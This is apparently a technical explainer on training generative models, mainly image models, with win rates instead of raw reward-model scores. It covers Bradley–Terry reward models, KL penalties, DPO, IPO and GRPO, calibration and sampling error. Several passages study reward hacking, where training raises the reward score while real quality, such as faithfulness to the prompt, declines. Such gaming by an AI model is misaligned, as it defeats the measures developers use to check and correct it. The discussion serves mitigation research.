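# Training generative models on win rates instead of raw reward scores

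## Preference data, reward scores and win rates

Developers usually train a generative model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate a very large collection of text or pictures. In the second, developers train it to produce outputs that people like. Nobody can write down a formula for a good picture or a helpful answer, so the second stage starts from human choices. A person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any output. The generative model then trains to produce outputs that score highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

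The reward score is awkward to maximise because its scale is arbitrary and it only estimates what people like. Some researchers therefore convert it into a win rate, the estimated chance that an output would beat outputs from a comparison model, and train on that instead.

### From choices to scores

Comparisons are popular because they are easy to collect. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. However, a choice only shows which output is better, not how good either one is. Converting choices into scores therefore requires an assumption, and the standard one is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

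The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a hidden positive strength. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score r, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where x is the prompt and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95.

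To build a reward model, developers commonly add a small layer to a pretrained network so that it outputs a single number. Lambert (2026), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the training loss for each recorded choice as −log σ(score of the chosen output − score of the rejected one). The loss is about 0.05 if the chosen output scores three points higher and about 3 if it scores three points lower, so training moves the scores toward the order that people picked. The data sets can be very large. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained an image reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare images from competing models without knowing which model made which.

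The loss depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose two pictures of a cat score 4.1 and 3.1, while two pictures of a harbour score 0.5 and −0.5. In both pairs, the first picture has a 0.73 chance of winning, and adding ten points to every harbour picture's score would not change this. *Poolwise* (2026) states the general result that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the Bradley–Terry loss, the accuracy on pairs or the ranking within the prompt. Human choices within these pairs therefore give no reason to think that a cat picture at 4.1 is better than a harbour picture at 0.5. Scores from a reward model trained on numerical ratings could not be shifted freely in this way, because the loss penalises any shift away from the ratings. For models that learn from comparisons, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking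 accuracy on unseen pairs, calibration and the effect on later training, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

The Bradley–Terry model also places a strong restriction on how preferences fit together. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) note in *Preference learning made easy* that if people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, the model implies that they prefer A to C with probability 0.778. The preferences of real groups need not follow this pattern. People may like A for its colours and C for its accuracy, and a single score per output cannot represent these separate reasons.

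### Training against a score

With a reward model in hand, the usual goal of training is to find the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) over outputs y from π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, which is the generative model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has moved from it. It is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the new model and its probability under the reference model, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The strength β converts this divergence into units of reward. At β = 0.1, for example, an average log ratio of 5 subtracts half a point from the reward. Whether a given β is large or small therefore depends on the scale of the reward.

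The KL penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the trained model may drift far from where it started and exploit weaknesses in the score. The result is called reward hacking, in which the reward model's score goes up while real quality stays flat or falls. For *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images in which one image had visible defects, such as bent or duplicated objects, and the other had none. HPS, a widely used image reward model, gave the clean image the higher score in 108 of the pairs, which is barely better than chance, so training on HPS alone does very little to discourage such defects.

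In a recent example, Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image model, only on a preference score. The score kept rising, but actual quality soon levelled off and then declined. The best checkpoint trained with the Arena reward model won 50.7% of comparisons against the original FLUX.2-dev, and the best one trained with PickScore, an older public reward model, won 46.1%. Both runs' win rates on faithfulness, meaning whether the image contains what the prompt asked for, fell below 50% and kept falling. The researchers' explanation is that a single number represents everything people like about an image, so gains in attractiveness, which are easier to achieve, can offset losses in faithfulness. The images became more generically decorative and left out things the prompt had requested.

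The exact figures are uncertain because the judge was an AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the study used one random seed. A second AI judge, GPT-5.4, put the same two checkpoints at 41.7% and 51.7%, which reverses their order. Still, neither judge found a clear gain from either run. Maximising the Arena reward model's score alone did not produce a clearly better image model, even though about 5 million human votes went into that reward model.

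### Diffusion models, DPO, IPO and GRPO

Most of the image models in this literature are diffusion models or close relatives. During training, a network learns to predict the random noise that has been mixed into real images in varying amounts. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, typically over tens of steps, each guided by a numerical encoding of the prompt. Flow-matching models such as FLUX.2 work similarly, but the network predicts the direction from image to noise. Computing the exact probability that such a model gives to a finished image is infeasible, so preference-training methods that need this probability substitute a quantity calculated from the errors in noise prediction.

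Direct preference optimization (DPO) is one of those methods. It trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss from above, but it replaces each output's score with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model.

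Identity preference optimization (IPO) also trains on pairs, but it starts from a different goal. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes this goal as maximising the probability of beating a fixed comparison model, minus the KL penalty. IPO's loss pulls the gap between the two log ratios toward a fixed target, 1/(2β), whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the reward behind IPO as the expected preference for an output over samples from the reference model, so IPO already trains on win rates, although it never calculates one.

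Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses reinforcement learning. The model generates a group of outputs for one prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Each output is weighted by its advantage. For image models, *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the advantage as the output's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

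### The win rate of a sample and of a model

The win rate of a single output is the average probability that it beats another output for the same prompt, drawn at random from a comparison model. If an image beats eight of ten images from the reference model, and each comparison counts as either a win or a loss, its estimated win rate is 0.8. Averaging the Bradley–Terry probabilities instead makes a narrow win count for less than a wide one.

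The win rate of a model is the average win rate of its outputs. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines both win rates for language models, counting a tie as half a win. A model's win rate against itself is one half, since every win for one copy is a loss for the other.

Researchers constantly report win rates, and Zhang and Ranganath argue that there is little alternative when a measure of a generative model must rest on preference data alone. They set two conditions for such a measure. First, when each model has only one possible output, the measure must rise with the probability that people prefer that output. Second, it must weight outputs, prompts and opponents in proportion to how often they occur. They prove that only win rates meet both conditions, if the term also covers measures that apply an increasing function to each preference probability before averaging.

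This allowance weakens the result as an argument for win-rate training. Under the Bradley–Terry model, applying the inverse sigmoid to each win probability recovers the difference in scores, so the average raw reward is itself, up to a constant, a win rate computed from transformed probabilities. The theorem therefore supports judging models by comparisons but doesn't determine which function of the comparisons to train on. The case against raw rewards has to rest on doubts about the Bradley–Terry model or on the way that errors and the KL penalty act on different scales.

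Win rates also depend on who judges the comparisons. In training, the reward model does, because asking people about every new output would take far too long. In evaluation, researchers generally use people or a separate AI judge. A model can therefore have a high win rate according to its own reward model and a low one according to other judges, which is reward hacking measured in win rates instead of reward scores. *RewardUQ* (2026) uses "win rate" differently, to mean the share of human choices that a reward model predicts correctly.

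### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Papers in this area often call the converted score a "calibrated reward", and the word invites a misunderstanding.

In the first sense, calibrating a reward means expressing it relative to a comparison pool. For example, a raw score of 4.1 becomes "better than 80% of what the reference model makes for this prompt". Balashankar and colleagues use the word this way, as does *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025), which gives two reasons for calibrating. A Bradley–Terry score often fails to measure how good a sample is, even when the reward model predicts human choices accurately, and different reward models have different ranges, which makes them hard to combine. This kind of calibration needs only samples and scores, so it requires no human review.

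In the second sense, used in statistics and weather forecasting, a prediction is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. When a reward model gives a 70% chance that people will prefer the first of two images, they should prefer it in about 70% of such cases. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins and averages the gaps between each bin's average prediction and the share of its comparisons in which people preferred the first image, weighting each bin by its size. A bin with an average prediction of 0.9 and an actual share of 0.7 has a gap of 0.2.

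Checking this requires human choices that the reward model has not seen, or at least trusted labels. *WildReward* (2026) uses half of a benchmark to fit a sigmoid that turns score gaps into probabilities, and reports an average error of less than 3% on the other half. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI judges to state probabilities that match the spread of human opinion.

A reward model can be "calibrated" in the first sense but not in the second. If a model's predicted probabilities are right, doubling all its scores doesn't change the order of the outputs or any win rate that counts only wins and losses. But a one-point lead becomes a two-point lead, which raises the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88. People's preferences haven't changed, so the model is now overconfident.

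Most papers on win-rate training use "calibrated reward" to mean a score relative to a comparison pool, which is more clearly called a win-rate reward. "Statistical calibration" is a clearer name for the other sense, agreement between predicted probabilities and people's choices. Reporting a calibrated reward in the first sense does not show that the probabilities are right.

Whether converting reward scores to win rates is worthwhile depends on how the conversion affects errors already in the reward model's scores, and on how well a limited number of comparison samples can estimate a win rate. It also depends on whether models trained on win rates are better than models trained on raw scores, apart from the effects of other changes researchers made at the same time.

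## How a score is converted into a win rate, and how good the estimate is

To turn a sample's score into a win rate, a developer generates other samples for the same prompt, scores them with the same reward model and works out how often the original sample would beat them. The result is a soft win rate if each comparison counts as a probability of winning, and a hard win rate if each counts only as a win or a loss.

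### Soft and hard win rates

Lee and colleagues use the soft version for image models. They generate N images for a prompt with the reference model and compare each image with the other N − 1. Image i then receives

soft win rate = average of σ(r_i − r_j) over all j ≠ i,

where r_i is its score. Each term is the Bradley–Terry probability that image i beats image j.

Balashankar and colleagues use the hard version for language models. Before training, they draw K responses to each prompt from the reference model and store the scores. During training, a new response y receives

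hard win rate = (number of pool responses that score below y + half the number that tie with y) / K.

Lee and colleagues rate images from the reference model and compare each one with a pool made up of the others. Balashankar and colleagues rate outputs from the model being trained against a fixed pool. Either formula works with either kind of pool.

Suppose four images for one prompt score 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0. The best image has win probabilities of σ(1.0) = 0.73, σ(1.1) = 0.75 and σ(3.0) = 0.95 against the other three, for an average of 0.81.

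| Score | Soft win rate | Hard win rate | Soft win rate with all scores divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.504 |
| 1.0 | 0.56 | 2/3 | 0.501 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 1/3 | 0.501 |
| −1.0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.494 |

The two middle images have almost the same score, so their soft win rates differ by only 0.03. But their hard win rates differ by a third, as much as those of the images that score 2.0 and 1.0.

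Dividing all the scores by 100 leaves the order and the hard win rates unchanged, but the soft win rates end up within about 0.01 of each other. A developer could cause this by accident, for example by leaving out a constant multiplier that the reward model used in its own training. For small z, σ(z) is close to 0.5 + z/4, so the soft win rate is then approximately the raw score with a different offset and scale. Multiplying the scores by 100 instead moves every win probability very close to 0 or 1, so the soft win rates nearly equal the hard ones. The scale of the scores therefore determines whether soft win rates behave more like raw rewards or more like hard win rates.

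### Which properties each version has

Balashankar and colleagues prove four properties of the hard win rate. It always lies between 0 and 1. A higher score never leads to a lower win rate. Applying an increasing function, such as a logarithm or a cube, to all the scores leaves the win rate unchanged. A random output from the reference model is equally likely to have a win rate anywhere between 0 and 1 against that model, so a tenth of the model's outputs have win rates above 0.9, whatever the prompt or reward model.

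The soft win rate shares only the first two properties. Adding a constant to every score does not change it, but most other transformations do, as the division by 100 shows. Its distribution also depends on the prompt. If all the images for a prompt are about equally good, and the scores reflect that, their soft win rates cluster around 0.5. Their hard win rates still spread from 0 to 1, as they would for a prompt with both excellent and terrible images.

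The uniform spread puts different prompts on the same scale, which raw scores do not do. Balashankar and colleagues took 10 random prompts from a helpfulness data set, scored 100 reference-model responses to each and plotted the scores against their ranks. For most prompts the points were far from a straight line, and the shape varied from prompt to prompt, so a given score can mean a high rank on one prompt and a middling rank on another. They call the reward model "miscalibrated" because of this, but the plot includes no human choices, so it does not test statistical calibration.

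The proof of the uniform spread assumes that no two outputs have the same score. When ties are common, win rates depend heavily on how ties are counted. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) also uses hard win rates, but counts a tie as a full win. For example, a reward might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, on a prompt that the reference model gets right 10% of the time. If ties count as half a win, a correct answer has a win rate of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.45, a gap of 0.5. If ties count as full wins, the win rates are 1 and 0.9, a gap of only 0.1. On a prompt that the reference model gets right 90% of the time, the gap is still 0.5 under the half-win rule, but 0.9 under the full-win rule. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that their win-rate formula is an approximation when scores have ties.

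### How many comparison samples are enough

A win rate from a finite pool is an estimate of what an unlimited pool would give. Balashankar and colleagues bound the error of the hard version. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is off by at most

√(log(2/δ) / 2K)

for every possible output to the prompt at once. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.34 for a pool of 16, 0.25 for 30 and 0.14 for the 100 responses that Balashankar and colleagues used. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the pool size, getting the bound down to 0.05 would take about 740 samples per prompt.

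These figures are pessimistic because they cover the worst error over all outputs. For a single output with a true win rate of q, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(q(1 − q)/K), where K is the pool size. At q = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.125 with a pool of 16, so the estimate can still easily be 0.4 or 0.6. With a pool of 100, the standard deviation falls to 0.05.

The proof covers the hard version, but the bound also holds for the soft one. A soft win rate is a weighted average of the hard win rates the output would have at nearby scores, and an average of errors can't be larger than the largest error. Both versions estimate the win rate that an unlimited pool would give based on the reward model's scores, so more samples do not correct errors in the reward model itself.

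Small pools have a different problem at the top of the range, where the estimate too easily reaches its maximum of 1. This happens even though the standard deviation with 30 samples is smaller there, at less than 0.02 at the 99th percentile compared with 0.09 in the middle. Matrenok and colleagues calculated the exact probabilities for the pools of 30 responses they used to train language models on mathematics and code. A response at the true 99th percentile ranks above all 30 with a probability of 0.99^30, or 74%. By the same calculation, a response at the 99.9th percentile does so 97% of the time. The pool therefore usually gives the same reward to a one-in-a-hundred response and a one-in-a-thousand response.

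This matters because training is supposed to find such responses. As the model improves, more of its outputs beat the entire pool, and they all receive the same hard win rate of 1. Their soft win rates still differ, but only slightly. An image that scores five points above every image in the pool gets 0.993, and one that scores six points above gets 0.998.

Some methods make errors in high win rates matter more. Matrenok and colleagues also train models for the best of k attempts, using a reward that rises steeply near the top of the range. With k = 4 and 30 reference responses, the standard deviation of the transformed reward is 2.6% of its full range at the median but 18% at the 90th percentile. The estimate also becomes biased upward, because the steep curve magnifies overestimates more than underestimates. When Balashankar and colleagues want the best of several samples to be good, they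 use e^(10u) as the reward, where u is the hard win rate. With their pool of 100 responses, beating one more raises this reward by about 10%.

The errors can average out if the developer draws a new pool at every update, because a lucky draw for an output at one step can offset an unlucky one later. Balashankar and colleagues draw the pool once and keep it, as do Matrenok and colleagues, who point out that this makes the sampling error a fixed distortion. If the 30 stored responses to a prompt include no strong ones, a moderately good answer receives the maximum reward at every step, so training does not push the model toward a better one.

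A larger pool is the obvious fix, and for language models it takes fairly little time to generate. Matrenok and colleagues generated 30 responses per prompt in about half an hour, compared with 10 to 12 hours for one training run, and they reused the pool across runs. At that rate, 100 responses per prompt would take less than two hours.

### Scores on other scales

The soft formula assumes that a score gap of one point means a win probability of 0.73. This makes sense for a reward model trained on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, but many scores are produced in other ways. Lee and colleagues use MPS, which was trained on human comparisons, but they also use VQAScore and VILA.

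VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers yes to the question of whether an image shows what the prompt describes. It lies between 0 and 1, so the difference between two VQAScores is never more than 1, and σ of the difference is never more than 0.73. A perfect match would beat a completely unrelated image only 73% of the time. A ratio formula avoids this limit:

P(A beats B) = s_A^α / (s_A^α + s_B^α),

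where s_A and s_B are the two VQAScores and α is a positive exponent. This is the original form of the Bradley–Terry model with s^α as the strength, or equivalently the sigmoid formula with α × log s as the score. For an image at 0.9 and another at 0.6, the plain sigmoid gives 0.57. The ratio formula gives 0.60 with α = 1 and 0.88 with α = 5. Only the ratio of the scores counts, so 0.02 beats 0.01 as convincingly as 0.9 beats 0.45, although the first two images are both almost certainly wrong.

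VILA rates how attractive an image is on a scale from 1 to 10. A one-point difference in rating has no fixed relation to a win probability. If all the images for a prompt score between 5.2 and 5.8, the sigmoid formula gives the best one at most a 0.65 chance of beating the worst. Dividing the ratings by 10 first, to put them on a similar scale to VQAScore, reduces that to 0.515. A developer therefore has to choose a multiplier for VILA, just as they choose α for VQAScore. Both choices require human comparisons, because the scores alone don't contain the information needed to make them.

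These choices also affect how much influence each reward has when a developer combines several. Lee and colleagues average the soft win rates from their reward models. These all lie between 0 and 1, but a reward whose win rates run from 0.1 to 0.9 will still dominate one whose win rates run from 0.48 to 0.52. With hard win rates, α and the multiplier make no difference, and every reward has the same spread as long as ties are rare. The drawback is that a reward model that provides no useful information about a prompt has as much influence as one whose scores for that prompt differ widely.

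Another approach is to train the reward model to output a probability for each possible rating. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to the digits 1 to 9 as its next word. The chance that A beats B is then the total probability of all combinations in which A's rating is higher. Suppose A is equally likely to get 7 or 8, and B is equally likely to get 6 or 7. A wins in three of the four combinations and ties in the fourth, so its win probability is 0.75, or 0.875 if ties count half. This calculation needs no sigmoid or multiplier, but it does need accurate rating probabilities.

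### Judges that compare two samples directly

A judge model can also take both samples as input and output the probability that the first is better, without scoring either separately. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build one for text by giving a language model two answers and a question about which is better, then training it on human choices. Averaging the judge's probabilities over a comparison pool gives a soft win rate that does not rely on the Bradley–Terry model. This takes more compute because the judge has to run on every pair.

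A judge like this may be sensitive to the order of the samples. Suppose it gives A a 0.7 chance of winning when A comes first and 0.5 when A comes second. The usual remedy is to run both orders and average the results, which gives 0.6 here. A's chance of beating B and B's chance of beating A then add up to 1, as Munos and colleagues assume throughout their theory. Averaging removes a systematic preference for the first position but cannot recover information the judge never used, so a judge that always picks the first sample gives 0.5 for every pair.

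Direct comparisons can also be circular. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people and three answers. The first person ranks the answers C, A, B, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them A, B, C. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

In this situation, the best answer depends on the comparison pool. Against a pool that contains only B, answer A has a win rate of 2/3 and C has 1/3. Against a pool that contains only C, answer B has 2/3 and A has 1/3. With equal numbers of all three, every answer has a win rate of 1/2. Two answers cannot switch order like this when each has a single score, because the one with the higher score has at least as high a win rate against any pool. A reward model that gives single scores cannot represent circular preferences, so it misrepresents what people prefer in at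 least some of the pairs.

### Whether the win probabilities match human choices

Soft win rates depend on the size of score gaps, so they are only as accurate as the sigmoid's probabilities, which rest on the assumption that the Bradley–Terry model holds. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares this model with an older one by Thurstone, in which each sample's quality varies according to a normal distribution. In Thurstone's model, a sample's chance of winning depends on the gap between the average scores divided by their combined standard deviation. With a gap of 1, the better sample wins 76% of the time if each sample has a variance of 1, but only 64% of the time if each has a variance of 4. The Bradley–Terry model gives 73% in both cases because it has no term for how uncertain each score is.

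To measure a reward model's statistical calibration, *RewardUQ* enters each pair of chosen and rejected outputs twice, once in each order. A prediction of 0.7 for the chosen output then also counts as a prediction of 0.3 for the rejected one. Without this step, comparing the predictions with the outcomes would show a 100% win rate in every bin, because the chosen output has won every time.

Published calibration errors vary widely. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an expected calibration error of 26.7% for Qwen-2.5-32B, a general language model, on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Training it as an ordinal reward model reduced the error to 10.6%, and adding labels for good, normal and bad answers reduced it to 5.2%. The researchers calculated these errors on the three quality levels, not on pairs, so a model could be well calibrated about whether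 an answer is good and still be overconfident about which of two good answers people prefer. The error of less than 3% for *WildReward* is for pairs, but its developers measured it after fitting a sigmoid to human choices. All of these results are for text, so they are weak evidence about image reward models.

More accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and accuracy for reward models on a standard benchmark. In the ordinal study too, accuracy rose from 70% to 91% as the calibration error fell. Choosing the most accurate reward model is a reasonable start, but it doesn't guarantee well-calibrated probabilities.

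A low average error can also hide large errors on particular prompts. Thies and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day. It rains on 20% of the first kind and 40% of the second, so the forecasts are right on average but wrong for each kind. Similarly, a reward model might give a 0.7 win probability to certain pairs of cat pictures and harbour pictures. If people agree with it on 90% of the cat pairs and 50% of the harbour pairs, the measured error for these pairs is zero. But the soft win rates, which compare samples within one prompt, are too close together for cats and too far apart for harbours.

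The standard fix is temperature scaling, which replaces σ(r_A − r_B) with σ((r_A − r_B)/T) and chooses the T that best fits a separate set of human choices. If someone has doubled all the scores of a well-calibrated reward model, T = 2 restores the original probabilities. Temperature scaling doesn't change hard win rates, and using them is equivalent to setting T close to zero without fitting it to human choices.

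A single temperature can't fix the cat and harbour example, where one kind of prompt needs larger gaps and the other needs smaller ones. Developers also usually fit the temperature to a single correct label for each item, which can leave a mismatch between the model's confidence and the actual spread of human opinion. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) found this mismatch in classifiers, using one data set with an average of 51 human labels per image and another with 100 judgements per item.

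A reward model will be overconfident about people's choices if its temperature is fitted to many labels that record only the majority's choice. Suppose that 70 out of 100 people prefer picture A to picture B. The best-fitting probability that a person prefers A is 0.7 if the data contain individual votes, but 1 if they contain only the majority's choice. Benchmarks that mark one answer in each pair as correct have the same problem.

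A well-calibrated probability does not show how much evidence supports it. *RewardUQ* compares reward models that give each score a range, for example by training several output layers and measuring how much they disagree. If one sample scores 2 ± 0.5 and another scores 1 ± 0.5, the win probability could be anywhere from σ(0) = 0.5 to σ(2) = 0.88. The ordinary soft formula would use σ(1) = 0.73. In the paper's experiments, model size and the choice of starting network had the largest effect on how good the predictions and ranges were.

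### Which pairs the reward model learned from

If the Bradley–Terry model does not fit people's preferences, the scores also depend on which samples people compared. Munos and colleagues prove this for a reward model that can give any score to any output and learns from unlimited data, with both outputs in each pair drawn from the same distribution.

They first show that the fitted model gives every output in that distribution exactly the right average win probability against the distribution, even if its probabilities for individual pairs are wrong. This is because training raises an output's score whenever its predicted average is too low and lowers it whenever the average is too high, so the scores stop changing only when the predicted and true averages match.

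Their theorem follows from this. Suppose the fitted model gets the win probability between y and y′ wrong. If y′ then appears more often in the data, the true average win rate of y changes by a different amount from the average that the old scores predict. The old scores no longer fit, so training on the new data must produce different ones.

The effect can reverse a ranking even when people's preferences stay the same. Suppose again that people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, but are evenly split between A and C. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can fit these preferences. If the three outputs are equally common in the data, A and B each have an average win rate of 0.533, so the fitted model gives them the same score. If C makes up half the data and A and B a quarter each, B's average is 0.575 and A's is 0.525, so B scores higher. If C makes up a fifth and A and B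 two fifths each, A's average is 0.54 and B's is 0.50, so A scores higher.

Disagreement between people is one common cause. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that covers preferences that depend on something the reward model cannot observe, such as who is choosing. The proof shows that if the pairs are a uniform random sample, the fitted scores rank outputs by their average chance of winning rather than by how much people value them on average. An output that most people slightly prefer can therefore outrank one that a minority values far more.

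The first result gives soft win rates an advantage in training. If the comparison pool comes from the same distribution as the reward model's training pairs, soft win rates can be correct even though the Bradley–Terry model is not. Hard win rates have no such guarantee because they discard the probabilities that make the averages correct.

The two distributions usually differ. The votes behind the Arena reward model, for example, cover images from many competing models, whereas win-rate training typically compares samples with those of a single reference model. A developer could reduce the mismatch by collecting human choices between the reference model's own samples. A judge that sees both samples is less affected by the mismatch because it can learn the probability for each pair separately, if its training data include enough pairs like those it will judge.

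## What the conversion does to errors in the reward

When the comparison pool is fixed, a sample's win rate depends only on its own score. The conversion stretches some parts of the score scale and compresses others, but a higher score never gives a lower win rate. It therefore removes offsets between prompts and limits the influence of extreme scores. However, it does little to reduce random noise, and it cannot correct a reward model that scores the wrong images higher.

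### Random noise in single scores

A reward model may score an image half a point too high because of an irrelevant detail, such as the texture of a wall. Across many images, such errors behave like random noise, even if the model always gives the same image the same score. The sigmoid shrinks them by an amount that depends on the gap z between the two scores being compared. Its slope at z, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is the change in win probability per point of score.

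| Score gap | Slope | Win probability | Win probability if the gap is wrong by ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.62 to 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.989 to 0.996 |

An error in the reward changes the win probability much less when two scores are three points apart than when they are equal. But the sigmoid shrinks real differences by the same factor. If an image that leads by three points becomes half a point better, its win probability rises by only about 0.02. A single soft comparison therefore separates quality from noise no better than the raw scores do. The conversion does give close contests more weight in training than lopsided ones, which helps if the reward model is least reliable at very high and very low scores.

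Errors in the pool's scores partly cancel out, but an error in the sample's own score pushes every comparison in the same direction, so a larger comparison pool does not remove it. An image that is as good as the pool images but scores half a point too high gets a soft win rate of about 0.62, whether the pool has 16 images or 1,000.

Hard win rates remove noise when the real gap between two images is large and amplify it when the gap is small. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If one image is really three points better than another, the noise reverses their order about once in 90,000 comparisons. If it is only 0.1 points better, the noise reverses the order 44% of the time, and each reversal turns a full win into a full loss.

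This is worst when all the samples for a prompt are nearly identical, because their hard win rates still spread from 0 to 1. If the differences are just noise, they now have as much influence as real differences between samples of very different quality. *GOPO* (2026), a method for training language models on ranks, has the same property. In a group of eight answers, the best always gets an advantage of 2, the next 1.43 and the worst −2, however close the scores are. GRPO can also enlarge small differences, including those between raw rewards, because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

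Judges that compare two samples directly are noisy too. *Think Before You Score* (2026) reports that the judge model Qwen3.5-9B was inconsistent on 54.7% of pairs when the two candidates swapped places, although its accuracy was similar in both orders.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, tested a sigmoid-shaped reward by adding noise on purpose. They did not train a model but steered existing language models as they wrote, by adding a reward to the model's own preference for each candidate next word. Their reward is

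B × σ(α(r − m)),

where B is the maximum, α sets the steepness and m is a threshold calculated for each prompt. They added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores that guided the writing, then graded the finished answers with the original reward model.

| Prompts | Raw reward | Raw reward with noise | Sigmoid reward | Sigmoid reward with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
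| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.33 | 3.31 |
| Reddit-style questions | 3.26 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.40 |

The results give little reason to think that the sigmoid is especially useful against noise. The researchers conclude that their method is robust to noise, and its results barely changed when noise was added, but the sigmoid reward was already ahead of the raw reward without noise. Adding noise increased its lead from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first set of prompts and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.09 on the second, where the raw reward did slightly better with noise than without. The results also concern a bounded reward centred on a threshold, not a win rate, because the method does not average comparisons with a pool.

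### Offsets and scales that differ between prompts

If a reward model scores every harbour picture ten points too high, both kinds of win rate cancel the error, because they depend only on reward differences between outputs for the same prompt. This is a small advantage, because such offsets have little effect on training with raw rewards either. Adding ten points to all the outputs for a prompt raises the KL-penalised objective equally for every possible model, so the best model stays the same. GRPO also removes the offset by subtracting the group's mean reward.

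Offsets do matter if a developer applies a sigmoid to the scores without first subtracting a reference score for the prompt. Two cat pictures with scores of 4.1 and 3.1 would then get 0.98 and 0.96, while two harbour pictures with scores of 0.5 and −0.5 would get 0.62 and 0.38. The same one-point gap becomes 0.03 for the cats and 0.24 for the harbours. Comparing each picture with others for the same prompt avoids this.

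Raw rewards are a problem when their scale differs between prompts. Suppose the best and worst cat pictures differ by 4 points and the best and worst harbour pictures by 0.4, although people see the same difference in quality. With the same KL penalty for both prompts, the raw reward gives ten times as much incentive to improve the cats. Soft win rates reduce that ratio to about five, because the win probabilities in a comparison between the best and worst pictures are 0.98 and 0.02 for the cats and 0.60 and 0.40 for the harbours, while hard win rates make the two incentives equal.

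Equal incentives are right only if the difference in scale is an error, and only human choices can show whether it is. If the harbour pictures really are almost equally good, hard win rates exaggerate the gap between them.

### Rare extreme scores

The conversion helps most with rare, very large errors. Suppose four images score 1, 2, 3 and 100, and the last score is a mistake. The raw differences among the first three are tiny compared with their distance from the fourth. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help much, because the first three become 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The soft win rates of those three images are 0.13, 0.33 and 0.54, so training can still distinguish them. The fourth image wrongly gets a win rate of 1, but it would get almost the same win rate with a score of 10.

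Extreme scores can also make the KL penalty ineffective. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed rewards, whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than at any exponential rate. It proves that a model can then achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model in KL divergence. If the errors are heavy-tailed but real quality is not, such a model's outputs may be no better on average than the reference model's.

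For example, suppose one in 100 million outputs from the reference model wrongly scores 10,000 or more, and training raises the frequency of these outputs to one in 1,000. The average reward rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01, because 99.9% of the outputs are as before. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.001, far less than the gain. With win rates, the same change raises the average reward by at most 0.0005, because the reward for one output in 1,000 rises from an average of 0.5 to at most 1. This gain is smaller than the penalty, so the change lowers the training objective.

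The protection depends on applying the sigmoid to each score. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a bounded function to the average reward does not work, because a few extreme scores can still raise the average with almost no increase in KL divergence.

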